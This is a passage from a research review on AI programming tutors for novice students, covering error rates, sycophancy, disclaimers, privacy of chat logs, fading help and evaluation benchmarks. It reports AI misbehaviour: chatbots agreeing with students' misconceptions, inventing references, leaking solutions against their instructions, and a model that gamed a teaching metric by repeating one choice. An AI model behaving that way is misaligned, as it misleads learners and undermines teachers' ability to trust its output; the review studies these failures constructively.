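Noviello, Sibia and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers*, used narrated animations to test whether clearer explanations could bring the same benefit. Each animation highlighted lines of code as the program ran, showed the values of variables, and used an analogy, such as looking for a bunny in a row of boxes to explain a `while` loop. AI drafted the scripts and animations, and a researcher lightly edited the videos. Students in the comparison group read a step-by-step text about the same code.

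The researchers randomly assigned which students would watch the animations in two introductory courses, with 151 students at Delft in the Netherlands and 961 at the University of Toronto Mississauga. At Delft, students who watched the animations scored 5.4 points higher on exercises immediately afterwards, mostly because of the `while` loop topic. In Toronto the difference was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The animations had no measurable effect on final exam scores at either university.

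Neither group had to predict or explain anything while studying, so the trial compared two passive explanations. The animations, which were the better-looking of the two, helped briefly in one course. The Delft students volunteered, while those in Toronto had to take part, and some of the Toronto students may have paid little attention. In an exploratory analysis based on self-reported engagement, Toronto students who were either very engaged or hardly engaged gained from the animations, while those in between did slightly worse with them.

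### How often the help is wrong

All these techniques assume that the explanation is correct, which it often is for short programs. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers judged AI feedback on student code to be correct in 55 of 60 ratings and partly correct in the other five.

Such checks can still give a misleading picture of what happens in class. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) tested a Gemini-based voice tutor that could see the child's screen. It taught Scratch, a language in which children build programs from visual blocks. In a pilot, a researcher planted 24 typical mistakes and discussed each with the tutor in a quiet room. When there was an error to address, the tutor missed it in 8 of 51 replies (16%). Then 23 children aged 9 to 13 used the tutor for a lesson, and it missed existing errors in 61.5% of 603 such replies.

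The researcher had begun each conversation by describing the mistake, while the children spoke briefly and mostly just answered the tutor. The tutor also ran on a newer version of the model in class, which may explain some of the difference. Little can be inferred from the percentage about text assistants for Python, but the gap is a good reason to test an assistant on messages from real students.

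When an automatic checker rejects an AI's answer, students find out immediately that something is wrong, though they may not know what. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) includes two such answers to Python tasks. One used a forbidden library, and the other changed a list without returning it.

A wrong explanation triggers no such check. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) looked at AI feedback on statistics exams. A student whose correct answer of €0.30 is rejected because the model solution reads "30 cents" will probably ignore the feedback. But eight pieces of feedback treated an ordinal variable as if its categories had no order. The explanations sounded right, and a student who didn't already know the difference would have no reason to doubt them.

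For `bar`, the equivalent would be "Python stops with an error whenever an index is outside the list." A student who believes this has no reason to look at the top edge once the crashes stop.

Learners seem to catch few of the errors AI assistants make. Researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology built an introductory statistics chatbot that made deliberate factual mistakes, and recruited 177 college students and adult learners for a study. Most participants struggled to detect the mistakes, even though they could also use reading materials and the internet, and the mistakes they missed harmed their learning. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) adds that errors are especially hard to spot for students who are already confused, who are also the students most likely to ask for help.

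*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out that when a chatbot changes its answer after a student objects, the student can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or is merely agreeing with them.

### Assistants that agree with mistakes

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a particular problem for novices, who often begin with a wrong idea. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured this harm in *Invisible Saboteurs*, a study of 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to try to improve each of two faulty programs that train a prediction model, with a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a note on any misconception in the student's message, but the researchers instructed one of them to support the student's beliefs.

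Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with a chatbot that corrected them, but only 5%, which is no clear improvement, with one that agreed with them. They asked both chatbots about the same number of questions based on misconceptions and relied on both about equally often. With the agreeing chatbot, however, they spent more of their time following bad advice, and their wrong beliefs did not improve. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

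Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one of the two chatbots was more agreeable, and they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Several blamed their own prompts for the poorer answers. One student ignored a chatbot's correct advice and then rated it as less reliable because it had disagreed with them.

The experiment probably exaggerates the everyday problem. The researchers made one chatbot agreeable on purpose and asked students to write down their theories first, which gave it more to agree with. The correcting chatbot also had help that an ordinary one lacks, from a separate model that was given the planted faults and checked for misconceptions before the chatbot replied. The experiment therefore can't show where an unmodified chatbot would fall between the two.

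Suppose a student writes, "The loop goes one row too far, so I should change `row + 3` to `row + 2`." The change would stop the crash at cell (8, 5), but cell (9, 5) would still crash, and cell (5, 5), which correctly returned 24 before, would return 19. An agreeable assistant would please the student by helping make the change. An assistant that first checks the student's theory against the code could reply, "Try cell (5, 5) before and after your change." This shows the student the mistake without giving away the fix or asking them to take the assistant's word for it.

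The correcting chatbot's design is worth copying. One call to the model works out what the student seems to believe and whether it is true, and a second call uses that information to write the reply. When GPT-4.1 was given an explicit description of the misconceptions, it corrected them without being told to.

### Warnings and highlights

Designers can also warn students that the assistant may be wrong, but a general warning can have little effect. Nine of the 23 children who used the Scratch tutor believed its answers were always right, even though they had watched a video explaining that the answers could be incorrect.

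Reminders inside the conversation may work a little better. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 199 students in a databases course answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor was often little help, and marks fell by a tenth of the maximum on average while students' confidence rose. Half of the students got replies that ended with a reminder to check the information. The researchers conclude that these reminders may reduce reliance on wrong advice. On one simple measure the difference was small, with 42% of students who saw the reminders keeping their original answer, compared with 36% of the others.

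Fan and colleagues describe another experiment in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot always expressed uncertainty. But the effects on learning were mixed, and the experiment's researchers concluded that such signals need to be more credible. Shorter replies helped learners detect flawed logic, which makes sense because there is less text to check. In another study that Fan's team cites, students noticed more flawed arguments when a social robot sounded unsure, but they still trusted its solutions too much.

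If every reply carries the same warning that it may be wrong, the warning can't help a student decide which replies to check. It may lower trust in good and bad advice alike, and students will probably stop reading it.

Highlighting the doubtful parts of the code is more specific. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) it writes, so an editor can mark the least likely ones. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) explains why this can mislead. A token may have a low probability because there were several equally good ways to write the code, but a programmer may take the highlight as a sign of an error. In `bar`, for example, the model might give `total` and `result` similar probabilities as names for the sum, and either would work. The paper proposes marking the tokens that a programmer will most likely have to change or delete.

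Highlights also can't show learners what is missing, because they can only mark code that is there. If the assistant writes `i < 10 and j < 10` when the condition should be `0 <= i < 10 and 0 <= j < 10`, every token it wrote is correct, so there is nothing to highlight.

A test result is a better signal for code. The assistant could attach a note such as "On a grid of ones, this version returns 8 at all four corners," which the student can confirm by hand and then by running the function. But a note that reports only cell (8, 5) would make the incomplete repair look finished. In a unit on indices, the student should pick the cells to test, because choosing good tests is part of what they need to learn.

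Signals of how far to trust a suggestion seem most useful when they concern a specific claim and give the student a quick way to check it. They are easy to ignore when they are general, or when checking takes more knowledge than the student has. Some students in the databases course did not want to check answers and thought someone else should do it. A course can make checking part of the exercise by giving marks for the tests a student ran.

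### Telling students what the assistant withholds

Bo and colleagues also used the databases course to test how much students should know about the tutor's instructions. Before using the tutor, one group saw its entire system prompt. Another saw a summary of its goals and restrictions, including that it would not give code or direct solutions. A third read an unrelated text. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds.

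Neither kind of disclosure changed students' marks. Students who saw the full prompt became less overconfident than those who read the unrelated text, and fewer of them began by pasting in the whole question. More of them put the question in their own words, perhaps because the prompt had shown them how the tutor was meant to handle questions.

Students who saw the prompt or the summary also came to expect a more helpful tutor, and their opinion of it fell further once they had used it. A description of a patient tutor that gives hints and clarifications is easy to read as a promise. The notice should therefore include what the tutor does badly and, ideally, how often it was right when staff tested it on questions from the course. Students in the experiment asked for this kind of information.

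A general notice at the start of term is also easy to forget. PeteChat shows its reminder of the academic honesty rules when a question resembles a current assignment. If the student persists, it offers to explain the concepts or suggests office hours. The reminder comes when it is relevant, but it can sound like an accusation to a student who only wants to understand an error.

For `bar`, the assistant could write: "I won't write the boundary test in this unit, because you'll have to write one yourself in the week 6 test. I can explain the error message or suggest a cell to try. Your lecturer set this limit." The student learns why the limit exists, what help is still available, and whom to ask if the limit seems wrong. Publishing the whole prompt would be more open, but the designer would first have to remove any reference solution.

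### Showing where an answer comes from

Course assistants that search lecture notes can show which documents a reply draws on. Li and colleagues designed PeteChat to name these documents in every reply and to show whether each was updated within the past week, within the past month, or longer ago. When students ask about deadlines and other arrangements, it also tells them to confirm the answer on the course website. The team added these features after an early version gave students outdated course information. Staff can see how often PeteChat answers without a source.

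An age label is useful for a deadline but matters little for negative indices, which work the same way every year. A link to the source is still useful there, because a student who doubts the assistant's explanation that `values[-2]` is row 8 can check it in a minute against a slide the lecturer has approved. The link should open the exact slide, since few students will search through a 60-page file.

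A source can also make a wrong reply look trustworthy. The assistant may find the right slide but misread it, and the student sees only that the answer has a reference. In early trials, PeteChat's model sometimes invented references, so the software that retrieves the documents, rather than the model, should add the source names to the reply. Li's team has not yet reported whether students open the sources or catch more mistakes because of them.

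### Who reads the chat log

Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers valued AI as a private channel for students reluctant to ask questions in public. Course assistants usually keep logs, though, so the channel is private only if nobody else reads them.

Many people want that log closed to teachers. In the survey for *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?* (2026), 64.6% of students and 71.4% of faculty members said that conversations must stay completely private from instructors. The survey concerned coaching, which can include personal matters, so the figures may be lower for programming questions. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) argues that students may be less willing to learn by trial and error if they know that someone may store and analyse everything they write. This is a serious concern in programming, where most first attempts are wrong.

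These views conflict with the English rule on reporting cognitive offloading to teachers and with Kapoor's idea of using requests for solutions to find students at risk.

Some designers try to inform teachers without showing them students' conversations. *From Prototype to Classroom* (2026) describes a quantum computing tutor that lets instructors ask about patterns across the class but never returns a transcript or anything that identifies a student. An instructor could learn that half the class is confused about negative indices and review them in the next lecture, but couldn't identify a student who has asked for the solution to every exercise.

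*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the teacher sees a short summary of each student's session but not the transcript. The teacher can then follow up with individuals, but students are still observed, and the paper notes that discomfort grows when learners feel continuously tracked, even if the purpose is to support them. A summary written by a language model can also be wrong, and a student who can't see it can't object.

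A reasonable default for most courses is to show teachers class-wide patterns and let students decide whether to share a conversation, for instance when they ask a teaching assistant for help. In a class of eight, even class-wide patterns can identify individual students, so the assistant should report on a topic only after enough students have asked about it. If a course needs individual reports, students should know this before they ask their first question and be able to read the same reports as the teacher.

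People other than the teacher may be able to read students' messages. The Scratch tutor sent children's voices and screens to Google, and Jacobs and colleagues got parents' written consent for this. A notice should therefore tell students which company receives their messages, who in the university can open them, how long they are kept and whether they can affect a mark. For the unit on indices it could read: "Your lecturer sees which exercises the class asks about, but not who asked. Your questions never count towards your grade. We delete them after the exam."

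There is still little evidence on whether such a promise changes what students ask. A course with several parallel groups could test this by telling one group that the lecturer reads the log and another that nobody does, keeping both promises, and comparing how many students in each group ask basic questions in the first weeks.

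## Fitting help to the learner and withdrawing it

An explanation of negative indices beside the repaired `bar` helps a student who has never met them. A student who already knows that Python counts back from the end of a list has to read it and compare it with what they know, only to find that it adds nothing. An assistant that gives everyone the same help will therefore suit some students badly, and one that gives a student the same help all term will probably suit that student badly by the end.

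### When support stops helping

*The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed teaching techniques that help beginners by reducing the load on working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. It found that worked examples and some other kinds of help lose their value as learners gain experience, and that some techniques can even harm those who know more. Tetzlaff and three co-authors later pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, they confirmed that students who know little about a subject learn more with more support.

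A beginner looking at the loop in `bar` can't tell which details matter, and guidance points them out. An experienced student already knows which details matter and now has to reconcile the guidance with their own understanding.

Giving learners more finished code doesn't always give them more support. Mihaylova and colleagues cite research on software that repairs students' programs. In that research, novices often struggled to interpret the suggested repairs, which could look very different from what they had written, while more experienced students found them more useful. A beginner may therefore get more from the one-dimensional example `near` than from a complete repair of their own function.

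### Strong and weak students with the same tool

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, watched 21 students in an introductory C++ course write a program that decides whether a series of numbers contains more positive or more negative ones. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which completes code in the editor, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. All but one finished within the 35 minutes allowed.

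Some students worked faster because they let Copilot write code they already had in mind and ignored suggestions that didn't fit. Others also finished, but the suggestions interrupted or misled them, and they overestimated how well they had done. Students with lower grades had more of these difficulties (a correlation of −0.50). Because every student had AI, the study can't show that AI widened the gap between strong and weak students, but it does show that a working program can hide that gap.

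Later results differ on which learners benefit. Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment in which a drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, adults with less education kept some of their gains when they did a task without AI. In Tran's comparison of fast and slow assistants, students with less prior knowledge gained most from the slow one. A tool that leaves all the judging to the user seems to favour people who can already judge, while one that sets some of the pace can favour beginners.

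### Estimating what a student knows

To adjust its help, an assistant needs evidence of what the student can do. Four kinds are easy to collect, but each can mislead.

| Evidence | What it can suggest about a student working on `bar` | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts | Two changes to the loop's limits suggest that the student has found the faulty part | A student who tries numbers at random edits the same lines |
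| Hints used | A student who needed pseudocode for the last boundary may need it again | Some students ask for hints to be reassured, and others get help from another chatbot |
| Test results | Passing at (5, 5) and (8, 5) but failing at (0, 5) points to negative indices | A failure can come from a typing mistake |
| A short question first | A correct answer to "What is `values[-1]`?" suggests that the student knows the concept | One answer can be a guess, and the question delays everyone |

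The short question is better than asking students to rate themselves, since the students who struggled in Prather's study overrated their performance.

Bayesian knowledge tracing is a long-established method for estimating whether a student has learned a skill. It treats the skill as either learned or not learned and updates the probability after each right or wrong answer. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% estimate that a student understands indices. It assumes that a student who has the skill still fails 10% of the time, and that a student who lacks it fails 80% of the time. A failure is then eight times as likely from a student who lacks the skill, so one failure lowers the estimate to 11%, and three lower it to 0.2%. (The full method also allows for learning between attempts.) But if the three failures were a missing colon, a wrong indent and a misspelt name, the student may still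 understand indices.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they built the Python tutor described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their students rarely got a program right the first time, so the method would have shown no learning. They used a language model to assess the students' work instead. It counts only serious attempts, such as adding a missing check, and ignores changes like adding spaces around an operator. It also rates the student's conversation with the chatbot, scoring "Please tell me the answer" lower than a question about what a parameter represents.

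From this, the tutor estimates where the student started, how good they could become with practice, and how fast they learn. It keeps many possible combinations of these three numbers and gives more weight to those that fit the student's latest work.

A simple sequence of hints could be enough for most assistants. *TutorTrace* (2026) describes a tutor that first asks a question, then names a concept, then gives a pseudocode outline with blanks. The student's behaviour can make the tutor start at a higher level of help, but it never gives runnable code. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of such tutors, notes that feedback fitted to a diagnosed error can still be vague, wrong or too revealing.

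### A fading rule for four exercises

A simple rule for fading help can use the six-step ladder for `bar`: a prediction (1), a failing input (2), the concept (3), pseudocode (4), partial code (5) and the solution (6). After each exercise, the assistant limits help on the next one to one step below the highest step the student needed. If the student tries the last permitted hint and is still stuck, the assistant allows one more step. The table shows how the rule applies to an invented student in a unit on indices.

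| Exercise | Limit at the start | Highest step needed | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair `bar` | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Find the largest value around a cell | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Average the five items around a position in a list | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Blur a small image | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the third exercise, the student writes the boundary test correctly but still divides by five. On a list of ones, the function returns 0.6 at the first position instead of 1. The student sees that this is wrong but does not understand why until the assistant explains that the average there covers only three items. The blur needs the same idea in two dimensions, and this time a prediction is enough help. The limit on help then falls to 0, so the student does the fifth exercise alone.

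The rule withdrew help too early after the second exercise. The function in that exercise has the same loops as `bar`, so the student may have copied the boundary test without understanding it. The limit then dropped to 1, and the student had to get through two unhelpful hints before a useful one. Some students would have opened ChatGPT by then.

It can also withdraw help too late. In the third exercise the student struggled with the division, but the rule treated this as weakness with indices and raised the limit. A cautious student who opens every hint before trying anything also keeps a high limit. A separate limit for each skill would prevent the first mistake, but in a course with three or four exercises per skill, the assistant would have little evidence for setting each limit.

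When help ends too early, the log usually shows failed attempts, but help that goes on too long is harder to notice because students get good marks and don't complain. The last exercise on each skill should therefore have no help, whatever the limit is. The rule for reducing help also ignores forgetting. A student whose help limit reached 0 in week 3 should get a short question before an exercise in week 9 to check whether they remember the skill.

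There is some reason to lower the limit in steps instead of switching the assistant off. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people. Those who had AI help and then abruptly lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had it. This doesn't show that withdrawing help gradually would work better.

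### Adapting the problems

An assistant can also leave its help unchanged and fit the exercises to the student. Chung's team tested this in a five-month Python course in 2025 for students at ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same lessons and chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students, chosen at random, got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, the tutor chose each problem's difficulty from four levels, using its estimate of what the student knew. It simulated many possible sequences of problems and gave the student the first problem from the most promising one.

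Students then took a written exam in person without devices. The analysis included only 770 of the 1,047 who joined, mainly because the researchers excluded students who dropped out or whom they suspected of cheating. Similar shares of both groups dropped out. Students with adapted problems scored 0.15 SD higher (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.28).

Beginners gained 0.215 SD. The estimate for students who already knew some Python was 0.008 SD, give or take about 0.2. This could be because a fixed order suits a typical student and beginners vary most in how fast they get going, but the trial didn't test this.

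Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adapted group got harder ones on average and, according to The Hechinger Report, spent about three minutes more on each. Based on a statistical analysis, Chung and colleagues attribute almost the whole gain to extra time and attempts. They caution that the analysis can't prove this, because students weren't randomly assigned to spend more time. Difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation, since in a pilot with only 28 students, harder problems helped those with prior Python knowledge but not beginners.

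The paper equates the gain with six to nine months of schooling. That figure comes from dividing 0.15 SD by the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that students in strong school systems gain in a year. Gains on a Python exam may not be comparable with a year of general schooling, and Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The students were also volunteers, and the certificate they could earn counted towards university applications.

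This is strong evidence for matching the difficulty of practice to the student, because students took the exam without help and the matching was the only difference between the groups. It provides little evidence about fading help, because the chatbot followed the same rules in both groups throughout.

### How far fading has been tested

*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an AI programming tutor that withdraws help. In the study, 131 adults did three short Python tasks, such as a bus-fare calculator, using a different tutor for each task. All three tutors ran on the same model. One answered questions and wrote code on request, and another only asked questions.

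The third tutor adjusted its help. It divided each task into decisions, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. If a learner was stuck on one, the tutor asked about it, then added a specific hint, then worked through a similar smaller case, and finally made that one decision itself. Whenever the learner used the help, the tutor went back to the first step.

| | Answers on request | Only asks | Adjusts its help |
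|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which it gave away the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Learners' frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Lines of code it wrote per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |

The tutor that adjusted its help wrote the most code but gave the fewest full answers, because it wrote code in pieces after the learner had made the decisions behind them. Learners found it more frustrating than the tutor that answered on request, but less frustrating than the one that only asked questions.

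The tutor often had to guess whether its help had worked. The researchers classified 515 occasions on which it reduced its help, and only 282 of them followed an answer to its question. On the others, the learner pasted in a program, claimed to be done or wrote about something else. Some decisions were still open when the tutor reduced its help. The tutor later had to make 29% of these itself when the learner's message had been about the decision, and 40% when it hadn't. The length and depth of the message made little difference. An assistant for `bar` should therefore check whether a reply is about the top edge, and ignore how much the student wrote.

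Hou, Lee and colleagues did not measure learning, and they analysed only people who finished all three tasks in one sitting. Their tutor also reduced its help within a task, so the experiment can't show whether help can be reduced from one exercise to the next, as in the four-exercise rule.

Other work is further from an answer. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a workplace training system that restricts help once, when the learner begins an independent attempt, and its developers state that this is not a validated method of fading. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* proposes an algorithm for deciding when students may use an ordinary chatbot. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) registers a classroom trial that gradually withdrew support for judging AI advice and tested students after the support ended. The trial wasn't about programming, and it was registered after the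 study, so readers can't compare its outcomes with a plan published beforehand.

Woollaston and colleagues propose, on the basis of theory alone, that feedback move from explicit corrections to subtle hints and then to none, and that an assistant remove its prompts according to the student's speed and accuracy on past tasks. They also want the assistant to distinguish finishing a task from lasting mastery, but speed and accuracy can't be used to do this, because a student who pastes answers from another chatbot is both fast and accurate.

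### Confidence, language and age

Students of equal skill can still need different help. Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, watched 20 students at the University of Auckland write, debug and reorganise Java code with GitHub Copilot. A questionnaire had sorted them by five traits: motivation, confidence, attitude to risk, and how they process information and learn new tools. The researchers found five ways in which Copilot's design made work harder for some of them:

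- Students who wanted the reasons for a suggestion had to look for them in a separate panel, where the explanations were long.
- Students who disliked risk had to accept a change before they could test it.
- Students who wanted to learn got little support for anything beyond finishing the task.
- Less confident students had trouble finding features and blamed themselves.
- Copilot offered whole solutions, which less confident students tended to adopt in place of their own ideas and more confident students found annoying.

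One student had wanted to work alone, "but it kind of suggested it so I'm just going to go with it". The study is small and didn't compare how well the groups performed. The last finding still matters for an assistant that estimates skill, because an unconfident student who accepts every suggestion looks like a weak student in the log, and responding with more help will make the habit worse. The assistant could tell the two apart by asking for the student's plan before showing any code.

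A student's first language can similarly distort the estimate. A student who writes short replies in a second language may understand the loop in `bar` completely, which is another reason not to judge replies by their length. Showing a failing input takes very little language, much less than pseudocode or an explanation of a concept. The published chats from the Taipei trial are translations, so the students evidently didn't have to write to their tutor in English, but the trial didn't compare languages. A sensible default is to accept questions in any language and show Python's error messages in English beside a translation, because students will see the English messages again.

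Age matters most for how much a learner will write. The children in the Scratch study mostly just answered the tutor, so an assistant for that age group can't rely on them to describe a problem. The US middle school teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) wanted chatbots to suit a pupil's grade as well as their skill. One designed a playful fractions tutor with hints and pictures. Another, whose pupils ranged from near beginners to skilled programmers, wanted the chatbot to give the beginners step-by-step support in building a drone simulation. These were plans, and the researchers didn't measure how such chatbots affected pupils.

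### Fit to the course

Help that suits the student can still use Python that the course hasn't taught. A general-purpose assistant asked about the crash in `bar` might wrap the addition in `try` and `except` so that Python carries on after an error. Students in a first course may not have learned these keywords. The change stops the crashes but leaves the same 36 wrong sums as the test `i < 10 and j < 10`. Even the correct test `0 <= i < 10` may confuse students who have learned only `i >= 0 and i < 10`.

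The teacher's method also matters. A lecturer might teach students to surround the grid with a border of zeros two cells wide, so that the loops never index outside the list. The repaired function then needs no boundary test, and an assistant that keeps steering students towards one contradicts the lecture.

Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bespoke Bots*, asked ten university science and engineering instructors to rank ten things they might adjust in a course chatbot, marking no more than three as high priority. Course materials came first, with six high rankings and four medium ones, and teaching method also got six high rankings. Seven instructors gave the chatbot's personality a low priority or none. One instructor described a physics instructor who was annoyed when a chatbot used a different symbol from the one in his course.

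The ten instructors disagreed most about fitting help to individual students, which three ranked high and four low. A data science instructor wanted the chatbot to fill gaps in each student's background. A programming instructor worried about doing so in a class of 600, because students sometimes need to stumble over things. Another pointed out that students in a lecture course need something in common to talk about afterwards. Fading makes this harder because students with different limits can't easily compare the help they got. Giving everyone the same exercises and final test would keep part of that common ground.

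Instructors' settings don't always have the intended effect. In Riahi's study, 27 teachers spent about an hour setting up and testing their own chatbots. The researchers then rated the replies using another AI model, which they had checked against their own ratings. By this measure, 19 of the 27 chatbots adequately followed their teacher's rules, and only 16 adequately served their stated purpose. Some teachers didn't understand what the settings meant, and some found that replies varied with the underlying model.

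Software can check the code in each reply against a list of language features the class has covered, much as CodeHelp checks for forbidden words, so the teacher need not rely on instructions to keep replies within that list. If the list is separate from the instructions, the teacher can update it every week without changing anything else. To test the teaching method, the teacher can keep a dozen typical student messages about exercises such as `bar` and resend them whenever the instructions or the model change.

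## Testing whether the assistant teaches

A teacher can resend saved messages about `bar` to check whether an assistant still follows the course's method after a change of model, but this does not show whether students learn from the assistant. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* ranks the evidence on AI tutors, with the quality of replies at the bottom, what students do with the replies in the middle and lasting learning at the top. A course can collect all three kinds of evidence in four stages, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

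### Stage 1: score replies before release

The first stage uses students' past questions and doesn't require students to take part. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, randomly selected 200 of 1,140 questions that students had asked online during a Python course, and kept 170 after removing those with personal data or too little context. An expert answered each question with hints but no full solution. A language model then graded each AI reply to these questions from 0 to 5 by how well it covered the expert's teaching points.

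The researchers also graded the answers that the course's staff had originally given, which averaged 2.9. Most current commercial models scored above 3, and an older open-weight model scored 1.8. The staff's average provides a baseline for interpreting a score such as 3.3, though the comparison slightly favors the models because the staff had been answering under time pressure. The automatic grades matched an expert's exactly in only 55% of test cases but came within one point in 92%, which is accurate enough to compare two versions of an assistant but not to judge a single reply.

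Teachers need to count solution leaks separately, because a reply can cover every teaching point and still include the finished code. Hossain and colleagues divide the number of leaks by the number of requests on which the course restricts help. Including unrestricted requests would lower the rate. For `bar`, a teacher could define a leak as any reply that gives both limits of the boundary test, in code or in words. Two teachers should score some of the same replies to check their agreement. Hossain's raters agreed more on correctness than on whether a hint was at the right level (0.81 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

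The test set also has to include students who don't cooperate. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far students followed the tutor's guidance in 9,490 chats, on a scale from −1 to +1. The averages were 0.59 to 0.80 in the benchmark chats, but 0.30 and 0.36 on two university platforms whose chatbots were supposed to guide students. A set of polite questions about `bar` will therefore miss many of the messages the assistant will get, such as "just give me the code".

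A small test with no leaks is weak evidence that the assistant rarely leaks. If 50 restricted requests produce no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, and 170 replies without a leak only lower that limit to about 2%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of replies. The teacher should also send the riskiest requests several times, because replies vary.

#### How CS50 compares versions

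By November 2024, about 211,000 students had used the CS50 Duck, the chatbot for Harvard's introductory computer science course. In *Improving AI in CS50*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues found code blocks in 22% of its replies, although its instructions ruled out direct solutions. The share rose from 20% to 25% when the course switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Some of those blocks were surely harmless examples, so these figures don't measure how often the Duck gave away solutions. But a short script can count code blocks in every log, and here the count revealed an unexpected change.

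The team then collected 50 real student requests and wrote new instructions that told the model to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing errors. For each request, 29 teaching fellows, who help run the course, chose between a reply under the old instructions and one under the new. The fellows preferred the new version by 54% to 41% when students had asked for code, but the old one by 53% to 46% for debugging. One fellow chose the old version because a single reply didn't show what help would follow.

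The team therefore had 72 staff hold whole conversations with two versions of the assistant at a time. Across 480 comparisons, staff preferred versions that had learned from sample dialogues to the original about 60% of the time. Staff were judging teaching style, and the team did not measure what students learned.

GPT-4 also judged the 50 pairs of single replies and reportedly agreed with people 82% of the time. That figure is generous, because matching any one of three groups (the developers, all the fellows or the experienced fellows) counted as agreement. A course that uses a model as a judge should first check the model's judgments against those of its own teachers.

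Teachers should repeat the whole stage whenever the model or the instructions change. *PromptDecipher* (2026) describes software for teachers who build their own chatbots. After each change to the instructions, it reruns every test chat the teacher has approved and flags any that have got worse.

### What tutoring benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can help a designer decide which models to test. Scale Labs' *TutorBench* covers six science and mathematics subjects, including computer science. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tests models on helping middle school pupils program a virtual robot with visual blocks. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) replays moments from real mathematics tutoring, with one model taking over as tutor and another playing the pupil.

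| Benchmark | What it measures | Latest scores |
|---|---|---|
| TutorBench | Explanations, feedback and hints on 1,490 examples, with a heavy penalty for giving the answer to a student who asked for a hint | Muse Spark 68.6%, then GPT-5.4 Pro 56.6% |
| CSTutorBench | Replies to 17 questions, scored for accuracy, brevity, tone and hints that don't give away the solution | Gemma 4 (31B) 89%, then Qwen3.5 (9B) 79% |
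| TutorMoments | Whether the tutor helps or holds back when experienced teachers would | No overall score; all seven models improved when the prompt explained when to do which |

TutorBench's scores are low partly by design, because it includes only examples on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. The latest date in its list of models is March 2026, so newer models may do better.

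Lane and Kageler's results are the most useful for programming courses. The models' scores for giving hints without solving the problem ranged from 6% to 81%. A model specialised in writing code scored only 52% overall, well below a general model less than a third of its size. Rewriting the instructions raised the scores of 10 of the 11 models, typically by about 11 points, so a better prompt can matter as much as a better model. They also found that small models grade leniently. One gave a tutor's replies more than 90%, while a person gave them 61%.

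A high benchmark score is weak evidence of teaching. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) had experts and automatic rules rate 12 AI tutors, then compared the ratings with what students learned. Some low-rated tutors produced learning gains as large as those from human tutors. The researchers suspect that fast replies helped, because in mathematics sessions students who got quicker replies sent more messages and did more correct practice.

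Training a model to raise its score on a measure of teaching is riskier still. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built a measure of how well each choice in a sequence of five learning activities suited the learner, then trained a model on it. The model's score on its weakest cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which version they were reading, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Because the measure scored each choice separately, the model could get the best score by repeating one good choice five times, and it learned to do so. An assistant trained to end every reply with a question could similarly keep asking about the loop in `bar` long after the student had understood it.

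### Stage 2: a small trial with an unassisted test

In the second stage, the course randomly assigns students to the assistant or to an alternative, gives both groups the same amount of time, and then tests everyone without AI. For the unit on indices, students could repair `bar` and then write a function that counts the mines around a cell in Minesweeper. The teacher would check the function on corner cells.

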